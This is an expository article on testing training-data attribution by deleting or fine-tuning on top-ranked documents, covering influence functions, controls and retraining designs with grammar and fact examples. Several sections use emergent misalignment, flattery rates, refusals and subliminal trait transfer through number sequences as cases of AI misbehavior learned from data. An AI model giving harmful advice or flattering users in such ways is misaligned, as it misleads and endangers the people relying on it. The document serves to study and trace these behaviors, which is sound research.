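# Testing behavior-rate attributions by removing or fine-tuning on top-ranked training documents

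## Behavior rates and attribution scores

Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. For a language model, these examples are documents, such as web pages or questions paired with answers. An attribution method gives each document an attribution score, which estimates how much the document raises or lowers some behavior of the trained model, such as giving harmful advice or refusing to answer. Sorting the documents by score produces a ranking.

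A ranking of this kind predicts how training on the documents affects the behavior, so researchers can test it by training again. They can delete the top-ranked documents, repeat the training from the same starting point and check whether the behavior becomes rarer, or they can train on those documents and check whether it becomes more common.

### How the models learn

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Most of the tests concern later stages. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make prewritten answers to prompts more probable. Preference training uses prompts with two answers each, one accepted and one rejected. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model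 as a reference. A "document" in DPO is therefore a pair of answers to the same prompt, and its effect depends on the contrast between them.

Retraining a whole model many times takes a lot of compute, so experimenters often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weight matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to each, and trains only the thin matrices.

Many of the tests rely on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, may begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same datasets have no comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone is not the cause. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer as emergently misaligned only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the domain of the fine-tuning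 data. The last condition excludes answers that only repeat what the model was trained on, such as when a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives risky tips to someone who wants to make money fast.

Some researchers explain the effect as the model taking on an "evil persona". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that it is predictable generalization, strongest on prompts whose internal representations are close to those of the training data. Under either explanation, the effect suits attribution research because the experimenters know from the start which training examples are bad.

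### Counting a behavior

A behavior rate is the share of a model's sampled answers, over a set of prompts, that show a given behavior. In a typical case, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) fine-tuned a model on bad advice and gave it 44 prompts, ranging from "hey I feel bored" to a question about pressure in the chest. They sampled ten answers to each prompt because a model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question harmlessly once and harmfully the next time. A second language model, the judge, read each question with its answer and graded the answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. If 198 of the 440 answers are misaligned, the rate is 45%, and each answer changes it by about 0.23 percentage points.

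Each of these choices affects the number. Paulo and colleagues report that their findings stay qualitatively the same with a slightly higher or lower cut-off, and that their judge's grades correlate at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. The mix of prompts matters more. Their questions about safety draw misaligned answers more often than their questions about the model's worldview, so the same model would get a different rate on a different mix. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and replaces the single rate with a profile of eight behaviors.

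Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) measured how often a model complies with harmful requests that carry a formatting instruction, using 120 prompts and 100 answers to each. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied abstention, measured as the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer.

### A smooth stand-in for the rate

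Gradient-based attribution uses the gradient of a quantity with respect to the model's weights, but a measured behavior rate has no informative gradient because it is a count of verdicts on finished texts. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves a sampled text unchanged, and occasionally changes a word and flips a verdict, so the count either stays the same or jumps. Researchers therefore compute scores for a differentiable substitute called the measurement function, written f(θ), where θ stands for all the trainable weights.

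One option is to write down answers that show the behavior and ask how probable the model finds them. Luo and colleagues took 300 questions, most of them with no known answer or with a false premise, paired them with responses that abstain, and kept them apart from the questions they used for evaluation. Their measurement function is the mean log-likelihood of those responses:

f(θ) = average over examples of [ (1/T) × Σ log p(token t of the response | prompt, earlier tokens) ]

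T is the number of tokens in the response, and dividing by it keeps long responses from dominating. This function is smooth and takes little compute, but it can change without a matching change in the rate. For example, training on a document that uses one particular wording of "I cannot answer that" may raise f without making the model abstain more often.

The alternative starts from the model's own answers. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let r(y) be 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The expected rate on that prompt is the sum of π(y | x) r(y) over all possible answers. Unlike the count, this expected rate is smooth, because the weights enter only through π. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, which gives

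∇(expected rate) = average over sampled answers of r(y) × ∇log π(y | x)

In practice, researchers sample answers, have a judge grade them, compute the gradient of each answer's log-probability, and average the gradients, weighted by grade. In *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a simple recipe for behaviors that no ready-made loss captures.

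Paulo and colleagues also centre the marks: from each grade they subtract the mean grade of the ten answers to the same question. Answers that are worse than usual for that question then pull one way and better ones pull the other, while features that all the answers share, such as being in English or offering advice, tend to cancel. Centring does not bias the direction of the estimate, because the gradients of log π average to zero across the model's own answers. (Including an answer in the mean that one subtracts from it shrinks the result by a constant factor, nine tenths with ten answers. That does not alter a ranking.)

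*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing reinforcement-learning problems and proves the corresponding result for accuracy, which is itself a rate. Its estimator is unbiased if the answers come from the current model and the marks are 0 or 1. The paper also shows that dividing the centred marks by their standard deviation, a common step in reinforcement learning, preserves the expected direction of each prompt's gradient when marks are binary, and gives a counterexample for marks that are not.

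Weighting answers by their grades, which run from 0 to 9, gives the gradient of the mean grade, which differs from the gradient of the share of answers graded below 3. For example, a document that moves many answers from 9 to 5 lowers the mean grade but may not push any answers below 3, where they would count as misaligned.

### The influence formula

Given a measurement function, the classical way to score a document is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimize the average loss over N documents. Give one document z a small extra weight ε in that average and minimize again. To first order, the best weights move by −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) × ε. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of f shows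 how much f changes per unit of extra weight:

score(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The behavior gradient ∇f(θ) is the direction in weight space that raises the measurement function fastest. The document gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction that raises the loss on z fastest, so the minus sign gives the direction the model moves when it learns from z. The superscript ᵀ marks a dot product. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse H⁻¹ shrinks movement in directions where the loss curves sharply, because a change there would raise the loss on the other documents more, and allows more movement where the loss is flatter.

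Throughout, f is higher when the model shows more of the behavior, and a positive score means that giving the document more weight raises f. Luo and colleagues use the same sign convention. Removing a document corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −score/N, and removing a document with a positive score should make the behavior rarer. Top-ranked documents are those with the highest scores. Some published work instead measures a loss, or a judge's grade that is higher for better behavior, and the sign of those scores has to be flipped before they can be compared with the scores here.

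A language model's Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it. The method starts from a closely related matrix that never has negative curvature, and treats the network's layers as independent. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature as the product of two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It keeps the principal directions of their product and re-estimates the curvature along each one. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

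Gradient similarity ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, so the score becomes the dot product of the behavior gradient and the document's learning direction. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing instruction data, derives this kind of score differently. One step of plain gradient descent on z moves the weights by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate, so the dot product approximates the step's effect on f. Many researchers also divide by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them and keeps documents with unusually large gradients from dominating the top of the ranking.

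The choice of attribution score can change how documents rank, as a toy model with two weights shows. The behavior gradient is (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Document A pushes the weights by (2, 0) and document B by (0, 1). The dot product ranks A first, with a score of 2 to B's 1. Weighting by inverse curvature puts B first, with a score of 1 to A's 0.2. Cosine similarity scores them equally.

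Even with a perfect Hessian, the score would not exactly match the result of a retraining experiment. The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training has reached it, and neither holds for large networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the formula as estimating how the finished model would shift if one document's weight in the training loss changed while a penalty kept the model's outputs and parameters close to their current values. A retraining experiment instead leaves the document out from the first step of training. Quirke and colleagues describe methods that come closer to this by differentiating back through the training run, but these methods need checkpoints saved during training.

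### Other ways to rank documents

Any rule that orders documents is a selection method, and many of them estimate no training effect at all.

BM25, a classic search-engine method, scores a document by how many of a query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Embedding similarity uses a separate model to turn each text into a vector and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to those of example answers. A judge can also read every training document and grade it against a rubric.

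Activation probes fall between these methods and the gradient-based ones. A probe is a direction in the model's internal activations that separates examples with the behavior from examples without it. The simplest version scores a document by how far its activations extend along that direction. A refinement subtracts the activations of the answer the model would already have given to the same prompt, since training on a document that repeats what the model already does changes it little. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derive both versions in *Concept Influence* as successive simplifications of an influence function whose measurement function is the activation along the probe. For DPO data, Goodfire subtracts the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's and compares the difference with the probe by cosine similarity.

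In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found little agreement between rankings from different families of attribution methods, so the choice of method matters.

### What a ranking claims

A ranking of training documents can support up to three predictions. The first is that documents at the top raise the behavior and, where scores can be negative, documents at the bottom suppress it. The second is that removing the first thousand documents should have a larger effect than removing the next thousand. Influence functions also predict the size of the effect, which is −score/N for removing one document and the sum of these values for removing a group, if the effects add. Cosines, BM25 scores and judges' grades are not in units of behavior change, so they support only the first two predictions.

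Documents that look responsible for a behavior may not be, so reading the top-ranked documents is not enough to check a ranking. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that the passages that state a fact are not necessarily the ones that most affect whether a model predicts it. Some influential passages only reinforced a common name or the usual type of answer to that kind of question. A list can also look relevant for superficial reasons, since Kowal and colleagues note that the top documents for a single example answer often share its wording and miss the broader behavior.

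Subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, is the clearest case against checking attributions by reading the documents. Researchers prompt one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too, though someone reading the training set would find only digits. Also, a person who reads documents and decides which ones look responsible for a behavior is doing the same job as a judge, so their approval shows that two selection methods agree, but not that either has found the cause.

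## Removing top-ranked documents and retraining

In a removal test, experimenters score and rank every document, delete the top-ranked ones, retrain the model from the same starting point, and measure the behavior rate on new prompts. A mistake at any step can make the ranking look much better or worse than it is.

### Scoring the documents

The final measurement should use different prompts or example answers from those used to compute the scores. If the scoring prompts include a question about boredom, the ranking may favor documents about boredom, and deleting them may change the model's answer to that question but leave its behavior elsewhere unchanged. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) avoids this problem in a simpler kind of model by computing scores from a random tenth of the test examples and measuring the retrained models'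 loss on the other nine tenths.

Paulo and colleagues used the same prompts for scoring and measurement in their main experiments. As a check, they computed the scores from half of the prompts, measured the rate on all of them and got the same pattern. This is reassuring but incomplete, because they had still used half of the test prompts for scoring. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) reports that a method for locating harmful rows in a fine-tuning set failed a held-out test. Epifano therefore studied the effect of deleting harmful rows chosen at random.

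Gradient-based scores also depend on the checkpoint used to compute them. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) measured how well influence scores predicted changes in loss as training went on. Their predictive power faded very quickly for the language model BERT. It faded more slowly for an image classifier, but was never high. The natural choice is therefore the checkpoint whose behavior the ranking should explain.

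### Choosing what to delete

When a fixed number of top-ranked documents is removed, copies of a few texts may fill the list, while near-copies just below the cut-off stay in the training set and have the same effect on the model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found so much repeated boilerplate in their corpus that keeping one copy of each sentence cut it from 341 million sentences to 163 million. Rankings can also favor short texts. When they ranked sentences by their influence on factual knowledge, 22% of the top ten were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the common step of dividing each gradient by its norm, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Deleting a thousand fragments removes far less text than deleting a thousand ordinary sentences, so a fair random control has to match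 the deleted documents in length.

Deleting too many documents removes material that the model needs for everything else, but deleting too few can produce an effect too small to distinguish from noise. Paulo and colleagues, for example, could delete a random fifth of their bad-advice data without changing the misalignment rate. Testing several sizes helps because, if the ranking is good, the effect should grow as more documents are deleted, with the top-ranked documents producing the most change per document. The decision-tree experiments deleted 5% of the data at a time, up to half, and retrained after each cut. Epifano deleted 10%, 25% and 50% of the harmful rows, and each larger set contained the smaller ones so that a difference between sizes could not come from a lucky choice of rows.

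Deleting some documents could also change the ranking of the rest. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) tested this for a ranking of training examples by how easily an attacker can tell that the model trained on them. It compared deleting 5,000 of 50,000 examples at once with deleting 100 in each of fifty rounds, ranking again after each round. The results were almost identical because the two procedures shared over 80% of the deleted examples. Behavior rankings may be less stable, but the result gives some support to the usual practice of deleting all the top-ranked documents at once.

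Many experimenters also retrain with the bottom of the ranking deleted instead of the top. If they delete only the top, the behavior may become rarer because those documents teach the model a lot in general. Deleting the same number of documents from the bottom keeps the two training sets the same size, so size cannot explain a difference between the runs. By this reasoning, Kowal and colleagues expect that deleting the most influential data should give the lowest scores for a bad trait, and deleting the least influential data should give higher ones. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the two deletions moved the misalignment rate in opposite directions.

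If deleting the bottom-ranked documents raises the behavior rate, those documents may have suppressed the behavior, or they may have had no effect on it and only diluted the documents that teach it.

### Training again

Retraining has to start from a model that was never trained on the deleted documents. This is the model before fine-tuning if the documents are fine-tuning data, or the untrained network with the same random initial weights if they are pretraining data. Continuing to train the finished model on the remaining documents would take less compute, but it would not undo what the model has already learned from the deleted ones.

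Experimenters then have to decide how long to train. With a fixed number of epochs (passes over the data), a smaller dataset means fewer weight updates, and the behavior may weaken only because the model has trained less. If they fix the number of updates instead, the model sees the remaining documents more often.

In Epifano's experiment, the training set has 13,698 rows, half of them bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. Every run makes 857 updates of 16 rows each, about one epoch of the full set. Deleting a quarter of the harmful rows leaves 11,986 rows, of which 5,137 are harmful. One epoch of this smaller set would take about 750 updates and show the model each harmful row once. Because the run continues to 857 updates, the model starts a second pass and sees harmful rows about 5,880 times in total. Fixing the number of updates therefore restores over two fifths of the harmful exposure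 that the deletion removed.

Retraining after removal can either use fewer updates or repeat some of the data to keep the number of updates constant. Both rules are acceptable, but the choice affects any comparison with the untouched model. Comparing with random deletion under the same rule is safer, because both runs then have the same length. Paulo and colleagues tried both rules and saw almost no difference.

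Two runs on the same data can also produce different behavior rates if they start from different random weights or use a different document order. Epifano pairs each run with deleted rows with a run on the full data that has the same initial adapter weights and the same random seed for the order. Paulo and colleagues instead average over twelve runs per condition, combining four initializations with three orders. Deleting a document makes the pairing imperfect, because every later document moves up a place and the model updates on different batches even if the order is the same.

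### Measuring more than the rate

A drop in the behavior rate is weak evidence for the attribution if the retrained model is worse at everything. A model that can no longer understand questions will also be less likely to give harmful advice or flatter people. Experimenters therefore measure other abilities alongside the behavior.

The choice of ability test matters because standard benchmarks can miss large changes in the quality of a model's answers. Epifano held out 200 medical questions and had a judge compare the models' answers with good reference answers. Average answer quality differed by more than fifty points between the trained models, but they all scored within one point of the original model on standard medical exam benchmarks.

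### Sentences that teach grammar

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most thorough removal tests so far. They studied how small language models learn 15 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. Their prompts are minimal pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "The dress crumples" and "The dresses crumples." A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

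Accuracy on minimal pairs is a behavior rate in the sense used here. The pairs are the prompts, and the rate is the share of pairs on which the model shows the behavior of preferring the grammatical sentence. When a phenomenon has several types of pair, each type counts equally. The measurement needs no sampled answers and no judge, which removes two sources of noise.

For their smooth measurement function, Dai and colleagues started from the margin m, the difference between the two log-probabilities:

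m = log p(grammatical sentence) − log p(ungrammatical sentence)

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−m). A pair on which the model is undecided has m = 0 and a weight of 0.5, while a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05. Pairs where the model's preference is weak or wrong therefore contribute most to the scores, and a change in the training data is most likely to flip these pairs. For each phenomenon, 307 to 462 pairs were used for scoring, and the remaining pairs, 18,416 in total, were used only for testing.

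Dai and colleagues trained five reference models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.44 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differ only in their initial weights. They scored every training sentence with EK-FAC influence functions, then set aside the direct evidence, the sentences that contain the construction itself, which they identified with hand-written rules from an earlier study. From the remaining sentences, they deleted the 60,000 with the highest scores, about 2.5% of the corpus.

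The test thus concerns sentences whose relevance is often hard to see. For test pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" versus "noticed herself", one top-ranked sentence is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It has a reflexive pronoun that agrees with its subject, but it lacks the relative clause that makes the test pairs difficult. Some of the "indirect" sentences do contain the construction, but the rules miss them because they use words that the rules do not list.

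Dai and colleagues compared this deletion with three others of the same size:

- **Matched random:** for each deleted sentence, a random one of the same length and with similarly common words.
- **Word overlap:** the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores against the words in the scoring pairs.
- **Direct evidence:** a random 60,000 of the sentences that contain the construction, for the five phenomena that have that many.

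Every retrained model used its reference model's initial weights and data order. There were 270 retrained models, including some extra runs that deleted only 20,000 sentences. The table gives accuracy on the test pairs for nine of the 15 phenomena, averaged over the five models. An asterisk marks the ungrammatical version.

| Phenomenon | Before deletion | Matched random | Top-ranked | Word overlap | Direct evidence |
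|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("those/\*that horses") | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 94.2% | n/a |
| Subject and verb ("The dress/\*dresses crumples") | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Passive ("insulted/\*smiled by Tina") | 86.9% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
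| Quantifiers ("No man has revealed more than/\*at least 5 forks") | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| "Ever" after "only" ("Only/\*Even Bill would ever complain") | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 82.4% | n/a |
| "Ever" in questions ("Should I/\*I should ever join") | 31.0% | 33.0% | 3.7% | 22.8% | n/a |
| Reflexive at the front ("It's herself who Karen criticized") | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 58.7% | n/a |

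Deleting the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting matched random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Measuring accuracy at the retrained model's best epoch or after all 40 epochs instead made little difference.

The result for determiners and nouns is more convincing than the largest drops in accuracy. The models had mastered that rule, and retraining without 2.5% of the corpus raised their error rate from 5.9% to 14.4%, while matched random deletion left it unchanged. The largest drops are harder to interpret. Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so an accuracy of 6.3% means that the retrained models consistently prefer the ungrammatical sentence. But the reference models had hardly learned that construction, and Dai and colleagues accept that in such cases the deletion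 may only shift a preference tied to the templates behind the test sentences.

The word-overlap control did little more than random deletion, except on "ever" in questions, so shared vocabulary does not explain the effect. The direct-evidence control also had little effect, which is more surprising, but this does not show that direct evidence matters less overall. The comparison is uneven because the top-ranked sentences are the most influential of their kind, while the direct-evidence control removed a random sample of between 13% and 87% of the direct evidence in the corpus. Sentences with the construction are also more common among the top 60,000 of the full ranking than in the corpus as a whole.

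Dai and colleagues checked for general damage by testing each retrained model on the other 14 phenomena. Deleting a phenomenon's own top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for deleting another phenomenon's. The damage that did spread mostly affected related rules. For the two kinds of determiner agreement, with and without an adjective before the noun, deleting the top-ranked sentences for one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points. The two shared 38% of their top-ranked sentences.

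Dai and colleagues report results at two deletion sizes for two phenomena. For determiners and nouns, deleting the top 20,000 sentences reduced performance by 5.4 points more than random deletion did, and deleting the top 60,000 reduced it by 8.6 points more. The first 20,000 account for over 60% of the effect, as expected if the ranking is correct. For subjects and verbs, the figures are 1.9 and 3.2 points. Dai and colleagues used the scores only to rank the sentences, so the experiment does not test whether the scores predict how much performance drops.

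Such tests are rare because they take so much compute. Scoring took 190 GPU-hours, while training the models took about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs, even though these models were thousands of times smaller than the largest in use.

### Starting from a known cause

Sindlinger and colleagues reversed the order of ranking and removal. They first removed a set of sentences that should be responsible for a behavior and confirmed that the behavior went away. They then checked whether influence rankings could find that set, which let them compare the rankings against a known answer.

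They chose four grammatical phenomena and a collection of facts, and trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each phenomenon, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contain it. Retraining without those sentences is essential because a model may learn a construction from other sentences, as Dai and colleagues' results show. In that case, the removed sentences are the wrong target for the ranking. At the largest size, removal lowered accuracy on reflexive pronouns from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is chance level. Accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%. But on sentences such as "There are few cars", it fell only from 98.1% to 91.3%. One reason may be that the rule for finding these sentences missed 22% of them, according to a hand check.

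Facts were even harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one, but accuracy fell by less than four points. They therefore continued only with the items that the full model got right and the model trained on the filtered text got wrong, which left 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other.

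For these items, the experimenters counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. To focus the scores on grammar, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the ungrammatical version from its influence on the grammatical one. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, the removed set's share of the top ten was 86% for "there are" sentences, about 50% for words like "anymore" and for a type of question, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, no influence method got above 35%. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, but this is nearly circular, because the experimenters had found the reflexive sentences by their word forms and the test pairs differ in exactly those words.

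A low share does not prove that the ranking is wrong. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were partly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself", and Dai and colleagues found that deleting sentences of this kind can substantially harm performance. Sindlinger and colleagues did not delete them, so the case for their relevance rests on linguistic judgment. The removed set is also an imperfect standard for judging the ranking, because its removal shows that the sentences matter together, but some of them may contribute nothing. Each condition had only one training run, and the full and filtered models read their data in different orders, so some items may have changed from right to wrong by chance.

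A method can be worse at finding a known set of documents but at least as good at selecting documents whose removal changes a behavior. On a mixture of good and bad advice, Paulo and colleagues found that a safety classifier identified the bad examples almost perfectly and EK-FAC did so less well, but filtering by EK-FAC scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

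### Retraining only part of the run

Most researchers cannot train a large model from scratch for every deletion. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a design that needs less compute. They start from a checkpoint saved partway through pretraining, change some of the documents the model would train on next, train to the following checkpoint and compare the result with that of the same stretch of training on the original data. They also restore the optimizer state, which includes running averages from earlier updates, so that training continues as it did the first time.

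The experiments used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. The 1-billion-parameter model was retrained for 500 steps and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150. Documents were replaced with others from the next part of the training data rather than deleted. In over 96% of cases the replacement had exactly as many tokens, so the number of updates and almost all of the surrounding text stayed the same.

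The measurements covered facts and exam questions that the model had first answered correctly at the end of the chosen stretch. Replacing the 1,000 documents with the highest BM25 scores for each science question in the SciQ benchmark lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. Choosing the documents by embedding similarity instead lowered it to 59.4%. On MMLU, a broader exam, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 76.0% with BM25 and to 86.0% with embedding similarity.

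The starting figure is 89.8% rather than 100% because repeating a training run can change the model's answers. Nadkarni and colleagues chose only questions that the original run had answered correctly, but when they repeated the same steps on unchanged data, accuracy on those questions was only 78% to 90%, depending on the model and the benchmark. They attribute the differences between identical runs to the way training is spread over many GPUs. Comparing with the original checkpoint would have counted this drop in accuracy as an effect of removing documents, so they compared against repeated runs on the original data.

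They also tested simple facts, such as the capital of France. Replacing the documents mentioning both "Paris" and "France" made the model less likely to learn the fact, but accuracy stayed at least 30 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which meant changing 17% to 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

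A partial effect like this is hard to interpret because the experiment doesn't remove any documents seen before the starting checkpoint. The model may still have learned the fact because the ranking missed the documents that mattered, or because it had already partly learned the fact from earlier ones. The test also doesn't show whether the finished model would know the fact, since it might learn it from later documents. All of the stretches of training came from the first few thousand steps of pretraining, long before a model has any assistant behavior to measure, though Nadkarni and colleagues note that a similar recipe could work at other stages.

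They selected documents by shared names, BM25 and embeddings, and did not test influence functions. If influence scores lose predictive power as quickly as they did for BERT in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, a gradient-based ranking could pass a 150-step test and still fail when the model is retrained from scratch.

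## Fine-tuning on top-ranked documents

In a fine-tuning test, experimenters train a model on the selected documents instead of deleting them. The selected set is usually small, so the test takes much less compute than retraining on everything else.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, experimenters take the model as it was before fine-tuning, train it only on the top-ranked documents, say the top 5%, and measure the behavior rate. They repeat this with a random set of the same size, and often with the bottom 5%. If the ranking is right, the top set should give the highest rate and the bottom set the lowest. The random set matters because any small sample may be enough to produce the behavior. When the training data was bad advice, Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% produced about as much misalignment as the full dataset.

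The top and bottom of a ranking can differ even if the order in between is meaningless. To check the middle, experimenters cut the ranking into equal slices, train a separate model on each slice from the same starting point, and compare the models' behavior rates. If the scores are informative throughout, the rate should fall steadily from the top slice to the bottom one. If they are informative only at the extremes, the middle slices should all give about the same rate. Paulo and colleagues used ten slices and found that the rate fell across the whole range, though not at every step.

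Another design adds the top-ranked documents to a reduced training set that does not produce the behavior. The experimenters train on the combined set from the original starting point and compare the resulting model's behavior rate with that of a model trained on the reduced set alone. Rosser and Lee tested refusals this way in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Refusals did not increase when they trained a model only on coding problems, but came back when they added the top-ranked documents. The reduced set teaches the model to answer questions at all, which a small selection of documents might not do. A fair control adds the same number of random documents from outside the reduced set.

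In the tail-patch test, experimenters train the finished model for one or a few gradient steps on the top-ranked documents. They then measure the change in the probability of a target text, such as the correct answer to a question. The test takes so little compute that they can repeat it for thousands of prompts.

### Needed or sufficient

Fine-tuning on the top-ranked documents tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behavior, given the starting model. Documents that are sufficient can still be unnecessary given everything else in the training set, which a removal test checks.

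Suppose a training set has 10,000 documents. Sets A and B each contain 500 that flatter the user, and the other 9,000 are neutral. Suppose also that 500 flattering documents raise the flattery rate from 0% to 40%, and that more of them don't raise it further.

| Training data | Flattery rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40% |
| Everything except A | 40% |
| Everything except B | 40% |
| Everything except A and B | 0% |
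| Only A | 40% |
| Only B | 40% |

Training on A alone produces the full effect, even though deleting A changes nothing. A ranking with A at the top and B just below it would fail a removal test that deletes 500 documents and pass one that deletes 1,000. Scores computed one document at a time may miss both sets, because adding or removing a single flattering document makes no difference. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems similarly produced most of the assistant behaviors they studied.

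Documents can also be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient to produce it. Suppose a model refuses requests in French because some documents taught it to refuse and others taught it French. Deleting the documents that taught it to refuse would end the behavior, but training on them alone would produce refusals only in English.

Documents can pass a fine-tuning test without having caused the behavior in the original model. A thousand newly written flattering answers would probably pass, even though the original model was not trained on them.

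Failing the test is also hard to interpret. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in pretraining data. They found features in four models' activations that correspond to things like manipulation and "uncensored" personas. Strengthening one of these features made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated such features. The top documents contained many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause emergent misalignment.

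Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did cause it, so the subject matter alone cannot explain the failure. The web documents may have failed because they do not look like an assistant's answers, or because people wrote them. They could still matter in pretraining, where a model sees far more text of this kind. The ranked documents came from a substitute corpus because the developers of the four models have not disclosed the pretraining data.

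### Order, dilution and repetition

The same document can have different effects in a fine-tuning test and in the original training run. Chang and colleagues, who introduced the tail-patch test, pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters for 187,000 updates, each computed from a batch of 1,024 text sequences. A passage near the start therefore contributed a small part of one update, and well over 100,000 updates followed. If each later update erased a ten-thousandth of the passage's remaining effect, less than a ten-thousandth of the original effect would remain at the end. In a tail-patch test, the passage determines the whole update, and the experimenters measure its effect immediately.

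A document may also have little effect on the finished model because the model already learned the fact from it or from similar documents. When Chang and colleagues took one training step on top-ranked documents, the probability of the correct answer rose by 1.42% for facts the model had got wrong, but by only 0.69% for facts it had got right. Documents chosen by BM25 showed the same pattern, so the difference probably comes from the model and not from the ranking.

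When the fine-tuning set is small, experimenters have to decide how many times to repeat it. Paulo and colleagues had 5,900 examples of each kind of bad advice and used 16 per update, which gives 369 updates in one pass. The top 1% is 59 examples, or four updates. Their learning rate takes ten updates to reach its full value, so a single pass over the top 1% would end before it got there. Training once on 1% of the data produced little misalignment.

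They also repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, so the model saw each of the 59 examples about 100 times. The top 1% then recovered most of the full dataset's misalignment rate, while the bottom 1% barely raised the rate. Neither version matches the original run, in which the model saw each example once among thousands of others. One pass may be too short to teach the model anything, and a hundred passes may make it memorize a few answers. Testing both is informative as long as the random control has the same size and number of repetitions.

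### The tail-patch test

Chang and colleagues designed the test so that they could evaluate TrackStar, their method for scoring pretraining documents, without retraining the model. TrackStar computes the cosine between the gradient for a correct answer and the gradient for a document, after adjusting the two gradients for curvature and for the typical size of each component. The curvature adjustment also gives less weight to gradient directions that many of the prompts share, since these mostly reflect the prompt template's wording.

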